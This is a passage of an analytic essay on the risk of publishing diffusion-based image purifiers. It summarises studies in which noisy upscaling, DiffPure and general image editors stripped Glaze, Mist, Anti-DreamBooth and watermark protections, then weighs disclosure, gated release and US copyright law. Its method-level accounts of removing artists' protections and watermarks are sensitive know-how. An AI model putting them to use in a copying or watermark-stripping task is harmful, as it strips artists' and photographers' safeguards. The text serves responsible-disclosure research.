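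ICML asks only for a reasonable effort, but that seems to include looking up how others have used the standard method in one's own field. A researcher who works only on classifiers might not know about those tests, but the tests mention DiffPure by name, and anyone who designs a diffusion-based purifier has to compare it with DiffPure.

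## How much does publishing a purifier add to the risk, and what can authors do?

The added risk of publishing a purifier is the harm it makes possible beyond what misusers could already do. If copiers already have a tool that strips protections from pictures equally well, publishing the purifier makes little difference to the pictures' owners.

Suppose that n₀ people a year try to strip a certain protection, and that the best method they have succeeds at a rate s₀. After a new purifier appears, n₁ people try and succeed at a rate s₁. If each success does an amount of harm h, then

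added risk = h · (n₁s₁ − n₀s₀).

Suppose 1,000 people try each year and 80% succeed. A stronger purifier that raises the success rate to 85% would add 50 successes a year. A purifier that works no better than the old method, but comes as a program so simple that 1,500 people try it, would add 400. Convenience can therefore add more risk than a better algorithm. Laboratory studies estimate only the success rate, not the number of people who try.

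### Purification compared with ordinary upscaling

The best evidence on success rates for artwork comes from Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected works by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures by each artist. They used the protected pictures either unchanged or after treatment with random noise alone, DiffPure with a recent diffusion model, an extended version of IMPRESS, or a method they call noisy upscaling. This last method adds noise to a picture, then enlarges it with upscaling software, which invents plausible fine detail and so replaces the perturbation along with the noise.

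Paid online judges then compared pairs of imitations, one from a generator trained on an artist's protected pictures and the other from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. Five judges voted on each pair, with ten pairs per artist for each method. Separate groups of questions covered the picture's quality and its likeness to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the imitation made from protected pictures, so 50% means that the protection made no visible difference and 0% means that it always made the imitation worse.

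Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against all three protections. DiffPure and plain noise also weakened them considerably, though less than upscaling. The extended IMPRESS, the most complex method and the only one that needs access to the generator's internals, offered no significant advantage. In 2024, someone copying protected images therefore gained little from a sophisticated purifier that they couldn't get from upscaling software.

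When Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on pictures protected with Glaze and took no steps against the protection, the imitations still won about 30% of the comparisons. The original tests of Glaze imply a figure of at most 10%, because imitations of protected works succeeded in 6% of cases and imitations of unprotected works failed in 4%. The gap probably comes from small differences in the fine-tuning software, since Hönig and colleagues used a standard public script and the Glaze team used its own. The best removal method raised the success rate against Glaze from about 30% to about 40%.

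A copier can also try all four methods and keep the best result. Against all three protections, this did better than a single imitation made from unprotected pictures. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the "best" imitation was the one that scored highest in the judges' votes. If four equally good methods each won 40% of the votes at random, keeping the highest-scoring imitation each time would give a success rate of about 62%.

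The study largely answers Shan and colleagues' objection that purification works mainly for famous painters, since noisy upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. But the study covered only ten artists, and the results varied widely between them. Protection held best for artists whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures, and artists can't check in advance whether they are in that group.

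The judges were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to help expose weaknesses in a tool meant to protect them. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people are potential customers, so artists can lose work to an imitation that is good enough for these customers. This is fair for people buying a poster or a book cover, but less convincing for a collector who knows the artist well.

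### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They thanked the researchers for warning them before publication and released version 2.1 with changes meant to counter this method.

Its main technical objection is that the upscaler removes the artist's work along with the perturbation, so the more protection a copier removes, the less original texture is left to imitate. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are therefore more exposed than heavily textured ones, and upscaling does the most damage to faces and high-contrast pictures. This is plausible and fits what purifiers do to brushwork. But the judges compared finished imitations, so the success rate of over 40% already reflects any texture lost in upscaling.

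The reply offers sample pictures as evidence for version 2.1 but gives no success rate. According to Hönig and colleagues, their methods also defeated version 2.0. They accept that version 2.1 protects against the methods they studied, but point out that every picture protected with an earlier version remains exposed.

The Glaze team later added to its note that it had first tested noisy upscaling with its own program, written from the paper's description, and that the code Hönig and colleagues then shared produced better pictures. So even specialists who had read the paper didn't fully reproduce the method at first, and a less experienced copier would presumably have done worse. Releasing working code therefore adds some risk beyond that of publishing a written description.

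### Filters and general image editors

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary filters already undo some face protections, methods closely related to Anti-DreamBooth, at least as well as DiffPure does. By 2026 copiers also had general image editors, generative models that change a picture according to a written instruction, such as to replace the background or restyle a photograph.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, asked four open editors of this kind and a commercial one to clean pictures carrying one of six protections, without adapting the models to any of them. The table shows how often four of the protections failed after treatment. UnGANable is meant to stop people from altering a face by first reproducing it with a face generator. PRC and VINE are invisible watermarks, and SIREN marks pictures so that their owner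 can show that someone fine-tuned a generator on them. "Regeneration" is a method designed to remove watermarks by compressing a picture and rebuilding it.

| Protection | DiffPure | Another method | General editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | 48.3% | 63.3% (blurring) | 77.8% |
| PRC | 72.0% | 68.8% (regeneration) | 74.2% |
| VINE | 0.9% | 2.4% (regeneration) | 12.2% |
| SIREN | 89.9% | 40.9% (regeneration) | 98.4% |

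In these results, the risk that DiffPure adds depends on the protection and on which other tools are available at the time. DiffPure gave a copier no advantage against UnGANable, because blurring worked better and changed the picture less. Against SIREN, it hid the mark in 90% of cases, compared with 41% for regeneration, so anyone who had only those two methods would have gained a lot from DiffPure. Someone who also has a general editor gains nothing from it. The editors also preserved the pictures better. For pictures marked with PRC, structural similarity to the watermarked picture was 0.775 after using the editor and 0.305 after using DiffPure.

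The editor's lead over blurring is smaller than it looks because Pleimling and colleagues tried eight instructions and reported the one that worked best. For UnGANable, the success rate ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the instruction and averaged 69%, so a copier who picked an instruction at random would have done about six points better than with a blur. VINE held up much better than the others against the editors, but a very slight crop cut its detection rate from 100% to 6.6%.

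General editors also compared well with tools that researchers had built to remove protections. Pleimling and colleagues took 19 pictures in the style of Van Gogh that carried the Mist protection, fine-tuned a generator on the treated pictures, and used a classifier to identify the style of its output. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions 1.3% of the time without treatment, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after a general editor. Even with the general editor, he was the top prediction only 4.1% of the time. Generators can already imitate Van Gogh before fine-tuning, a weakness that Shan and colleagues had also criticised in the evaluation of IMPRESS.

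In a small study, human judges compared pictures of cats, again with Mist as the protection. They preferred the commercial editor's results to those from LightShed and noisy upscaling by wide margins. They also preferred them to results from pictures that had never been protected more than 80% of the time. For the open editor, Pleimling and colleagues found no significant difference from unprotected pictures. But they found none for untreated Mist pictures either, so the study can't show that the open editor had much protection to remove. Only 15 people took part in the comparison with unprotected pictures, and six in the comparison with LightShed and noisy upscaling.

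Knowing about the editor in advance didn't help owners much. When the researchers took an open editor into account while calculating UnGANable's perturbations, about three of 17 pictures kept their protection. A similar change to SIREN failed completely. The researchers made these adaptations quickly, having just broken the protections, and the original designers might do better.

The commercial model cost about $73 for the whole set of experiments. Anyone who can use an image editor can now attempt what required a specialist in 2023, so the risk a new purifier adds has to be judged against what people can already do.

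### Where the idea came from

One more purifier probably adds little risk against protections that general editors already defeat. But the same argument applies to every new paper, and a long series of papers can add a good deal of risk even if each one adds almost nothing. This raises the question of whether copiers would have had these methods without research on defending classifiers.

Noisy upscaling, the most effective method in the 2024 user study, clearly draws on research on adversarial-robustness defences. Hönig and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Mustafa and colleagues that proposed upscaling as a defence for classifiers, and the Glaze team describes noisy upscaling as working on principles similar to DiffPure's. GrIDPure was a direct adaptation of DiffPure.

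But researchers had developed the same operation separately for image editing. SDEdit, published in 2021, adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model rebuild it, as DiffPure does. Its inventors wanted to turn rough sketches and crude edits into realistic pictures. Two of the open editors that Pleimling and colleagues tested work this way. Companies would surely have built such editors if nobody had ever attacked a classifier, and sooner or later someone copying images would have noticed that protections didn't survive the editing.

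Purification research did more to explain how image protections could be removed than to provide the tools for removing them. It established that adding and removing noise weakens adversarial perturbations in particular, so anyone interested in removing protections had a method to try. This probably brought their removal forward by months or years, though nobody can say how many. Without the research, the extra time would have mattered to an illustrator whose work was current in 2023.

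### The dispute over publication

Nicholas Carlini's *Why I attack* (2024) gives the fullest argument for publishing quickly. Carlini was one of the researchers behind the 2024 user study, and he wrote the essay after Ben Zhao, whose group makes Glaze, criticised him on a public Discord server.

Carlini sorts security flaws by whether the people who built a system can repair it. As a student, he found a flaw in Berkeley's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' enrolment, and he kept quiet about it for four years. The university could in principle repair the system but was slow to, and students had to use it, so publishing the flaw would have helped only attackers. When he found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw.

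Carlini puts Glaze at the other extreme, with broken encryption, because artists can't update pictures that others have already downloaded. Each day the attack stays unpublished, more artists post work under a protection that doesn't hold. He concludes that publishing early is "strictly better" than waiting.

"Strictly" is too strong. Publication can protect artists who hear about the flaw and hold back their next picture, but it can also hurt artists whose pictures are already online, by bringing the method to copiers who would never have found it. Which effect is larger depends on how many artists change what they do and how many copiers learn something new. Carlini would answer that the older pictures would have become vulnerable anyway, because methods like this don't stay secret. He mentions that another group independently discovered one of his attacks on language models and published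 it a week after he did. This answer is convincing for noisy upscaling, because that method differs by a single step from a treatment the Glaze team had already tested in its own paper. It would be weaker for a method that took years of specialised work.

The Glaze team focuses on the artists who are being copied now. It thinks the 2024 study's message is that imperfect protection is worse than none, and it disagrees: "Security is an ongoing battle." Virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes, but people are still better off with them. The team believes artists know that no tool is final and will apply new versions as they appear. It suggests that the researchers "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience".

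The comparison with spam filters is only partly right, because an updated filter protects the same inbox from future spam, but an updated Glaze can't protect a painting that a copier has already saved. Carlini's comparison with encryption is also imperfect. Breaking a cipher reveals the whole message, but purification leaves the copier with a damaged picture and, for some artists, a poor imitation.

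Hönig and colleagues also make a narrower claim than the one the Glaze team rejects. They write that an insecure tool may persuade artists that it is safe to release their work, and so leave them worse off than if they had been more cautious. Whether it does depends on what an artist would do without the tool. An illustrator who gets commissions through an online portfolio will post pictures anyway, so a protection that stops even some copiers is worth having, as long as it doesn't spoil the pictures. A painter who would otherwise have kept new work offline may be worse off for trusting the tool. Neither side cites a survey of Glaze's users that could show how common each case is, and the argument about false security can't be settled without one.

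The two sides agree more on practice than their tone suggests. Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the makers of the protections before publishing, and Glaze's developers used what they learned from them in version 2.1. The two sides also disagree more about results than about software. An artist deciding whether to rely on Glaze needs to know that noisy upscaling defeats it about half the time, but has no use for a program that does it.

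### Assessing an imagined purifier

The dispute is about research that set out to break protections. The same considerations apply, in a different order, to a group that has built a purifier to defend classifiers. Suppose the group's new purifier works on full-size photographs, raises a classifier's robust accuracy from 44% to 52% under the strongest adaptive attack the group can run, and cuts the time per picture from four seconds to one.

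With the purifier, a website that receives 1,000 attacked pictures a day would mislabel about 80 fewer of them, if its attackers are as capable as the simulated ones. A better attack could later shrink this gain, as happened with DiffPure.

Someone who wants to copy an illustrator's style could run a purifier on paintings protected with Glaze or Mist. Someone who wants to fake pictures of a former partner could run it on portraits protected with Anti-DreamBooth. A company could clean millions of downloaded pictures before training and strip Nightshade without knowing it was there. A face-search service could use it on cloaked photographs, and a person spreading a generated picture could use it to erase the watermark. A group publishing a purifier needs this list to know which protections to test, even if it thinks some of these misuses are less likely than others.

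To measure the added risk, the group treats the same protected pictures with its purifier, a blur, noisy upscaling and a general editor. Suppose that in a style test like the one by Hönig and colleagues, the purifier wins 41% of the votes and upscaling wins 43%. With 500 votes for each method, the difference has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and more if judges tend to agree about the same picture. The group can therefore rule out a large increase in risk over upscaling, but not a small one.

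Now suppose the purifier hides one particular watermark in 60% of pictures, while the best existing method hides it in 20%. The purifier does add risk here, and readers would miss that if the paper covered both results with a single sentence about "dual use".

Speed matters mainly to misusers with many images. A person with 24 paintings won't care whether the job takes 24 seconds or a minute and a half. For the company with ten million pictures, the new purifier cuts the time on one graphics processor from about 463 days to 116, which may decide whether the company cleans the collection at all.

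Once other people have copied a purifier's code, the group that published it can't withdraw it. The owner of a stripped picture can't protect it again, and the watermark's maker can change the mark only on future pictures. But a better attack may weaken the purifier as a defence within a year. An assessment that compares today's benefit with today's harm will therefore tend to overstate the case for publishing.

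These results do not justify withholding the purifier. The measured increase in risk is small for style mimicry, though the watermark result calls for some precautions. In its impact statement, the group could report that the purifier weakens Glaze about as much as enlargement software does and hides the watermark three times as often as any earlier method, and then describe what it has done about the watermark problem. An artist or a watermark designer would learn far more from those three or four sentences than from the statements in recent purification papers.

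### Testing, warning and gated release

The other remedies depend on testing purifiers on protective perturbations, because without such tests nobody knows whom to warn or what to withhold. The tests need to include ordinary tools for comparison. Pleimling and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a removal tool compare it with general editors, to show that the tool is worth having. Designers of purifiers can use the same comparison to judge whether a purifier is dangerous. For example, DiffPure lets a face generator recognise 48% of protected faces, but a blur does so for 63%, so reporting the DiffPure figure alone would exaggerate the danger.

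Such tests take money and time. Automatic measures of style are unreliable, and a study with human judges needs an ethics board's approval, pictures from living artists and checks for careless answers. A group without those resources could start with watermarks and faces, where software can score the result, and state that it hasn't tested style. It can report which protection failed and how large the effect was without publishing the settings that worked best.

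Authors need to report a protection's success against their purifier as carefully as its failure. If a protection survives the purifier at the purifier's default strength, someone copying the work may still defeat it by adding more noise. Artists who read only "Glaze withstands the new purifier" would gain the false confidence that Hönig and colleagues warn about.

Warning toolmakers takes little effort and can help, as it did in 2024. The Glaze team had version 2.1 ready when it published its reply, so artists who updated had some protection from the start. Pleimling and colleagues also told the makers of all six protections before submitting their paper. How long to wait after a warning depends on what the toolmakers can still fix, which is Carlini's distinction applied to purifiers. If a company runs a watermark detector on its own servers, it may be able to retrain the detector to recognise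 purified copies, including copies of old pictures, so a wait of two or three months is reasonable. If the protection is inside pictures that people have already downloaded, a long wait mostly increases the number of such pictures.

With gated release, a group publishes its paper but gives code or trained models only to people who explain what they want them for. The Glaze team's weaker first attempt at noisy upscaling suggests that this can hold back imitators for a while, but it does so only if the method is hard to rebuild. Pleimling and colleagues released their code "after verifying that their release poses no safety concerns" but don't say what they checked. Withholding it would have achieved little, since the attack is a short instruction to an existing editor.

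Restricting access to a purifier's code also makes defences harder to check. Kassis and colleagues found the faults in earlier tests of purifiers by examining the code, and operators who had trusted the inflated figures needed that check. Any restriction would have to let such testers in, including those who hope to prove the purifier's developers wrong. Secrecy has not worked well for tools that protect artists' images either. The Glaze team could not share its code with Hönig and colleagues, who broke the protection anyway by running the public program.

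Conference rules give researchers reasons both to withhold a purifier and to release it. USENIX Security, which published both Glaze and LightShed, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their research since 2025. Its open-science policy also expects them to share code and data by default and to justify any exception. Researchers could satisfy both rules by stating what they are withholding, from whom and until when. A fixed end date is important because without one, the published results stay harder to check.

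For the imagined purifier, the group might immediately publish the paper and the code for small test pictures, warn the watermark's maker, and withhold the full-size model for three months from everyone except researchers who want to test it. The delay would not help artists, though they would benefit from the published comparison.

### Does US copyright law reach protective perturbations?

Shan and colleagues left open whether purifying a picture protected with Glaze violates Section 1201 of US copyright law. The section defines circumvention to include removing or impairing a technical measure. Purification impairs Glaze, but Glaze may not be the kind of measure the section covers.

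The ban on the act of circumvention covers only measures that control access to a work. Such a measure, like a password or the encryption on a film disc, requires information or a process authorised by the owner before anyone can access the work. A painting protected with Glaze opens in any browser, and a generator can also read the file, though the perturbation changes what it learns. An artist's lawyer could argue that the generator has no real access to the work until someone purifies it, but that is a very broad reading of "access".

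The section has a different rule for measures that protect an owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. It forbids making or distributing tools to circumvent them, but not circumvention itself. The ban covers tools that are designed primarily for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for it. Glaze fits this rule somewhat better, since it is meant to limit what a copier can do with a picture. But it doesn't prevent copying, and copyright doesn't protect a style as such, so the artist would have to name a protected right that the perturbation restricts.

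If a court accepted that argument, the purpose of the software would matter a great deal. A purifier built to defend classifiers, and used by companies for that purpose, would be hard to treat as a circumvention tool. LightShed would be easier to treat as one, and so would the same purifier if someone advertised it for cleaning protected art. The section has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but Congress wrote them with ciphers and computer systems in mind, and research on perturbed paintings fits neither very well.

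Section 1202 protects copyright management information, such as a work's title, the name of its author or owner, and the terms for using it. It forbids people from intentionally removing this information without permission if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will enable or hide an infringement. Section 1202 probably doesn't cover perturbations from Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, because they don't convey any of that information. It probably does cover a watermark that encodes a photographer's name, and someone who purifies a photograph with such a watermark to hide whose it is, then sells copies, would be at real risk of liability.

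The intent requirement protects most users of purifiers. A website that cleans every upload before classification isn't trying to remove anyone's name, and usually won't know which pictures contain one. A company that purifies a training set is less protected if it knows that many of the pictures carry owners' watermarks. Marks that only identify a picture as computer-generated are a separate case, because they may name a company's software rather than an author, and the picture may have no copyright to infringe.
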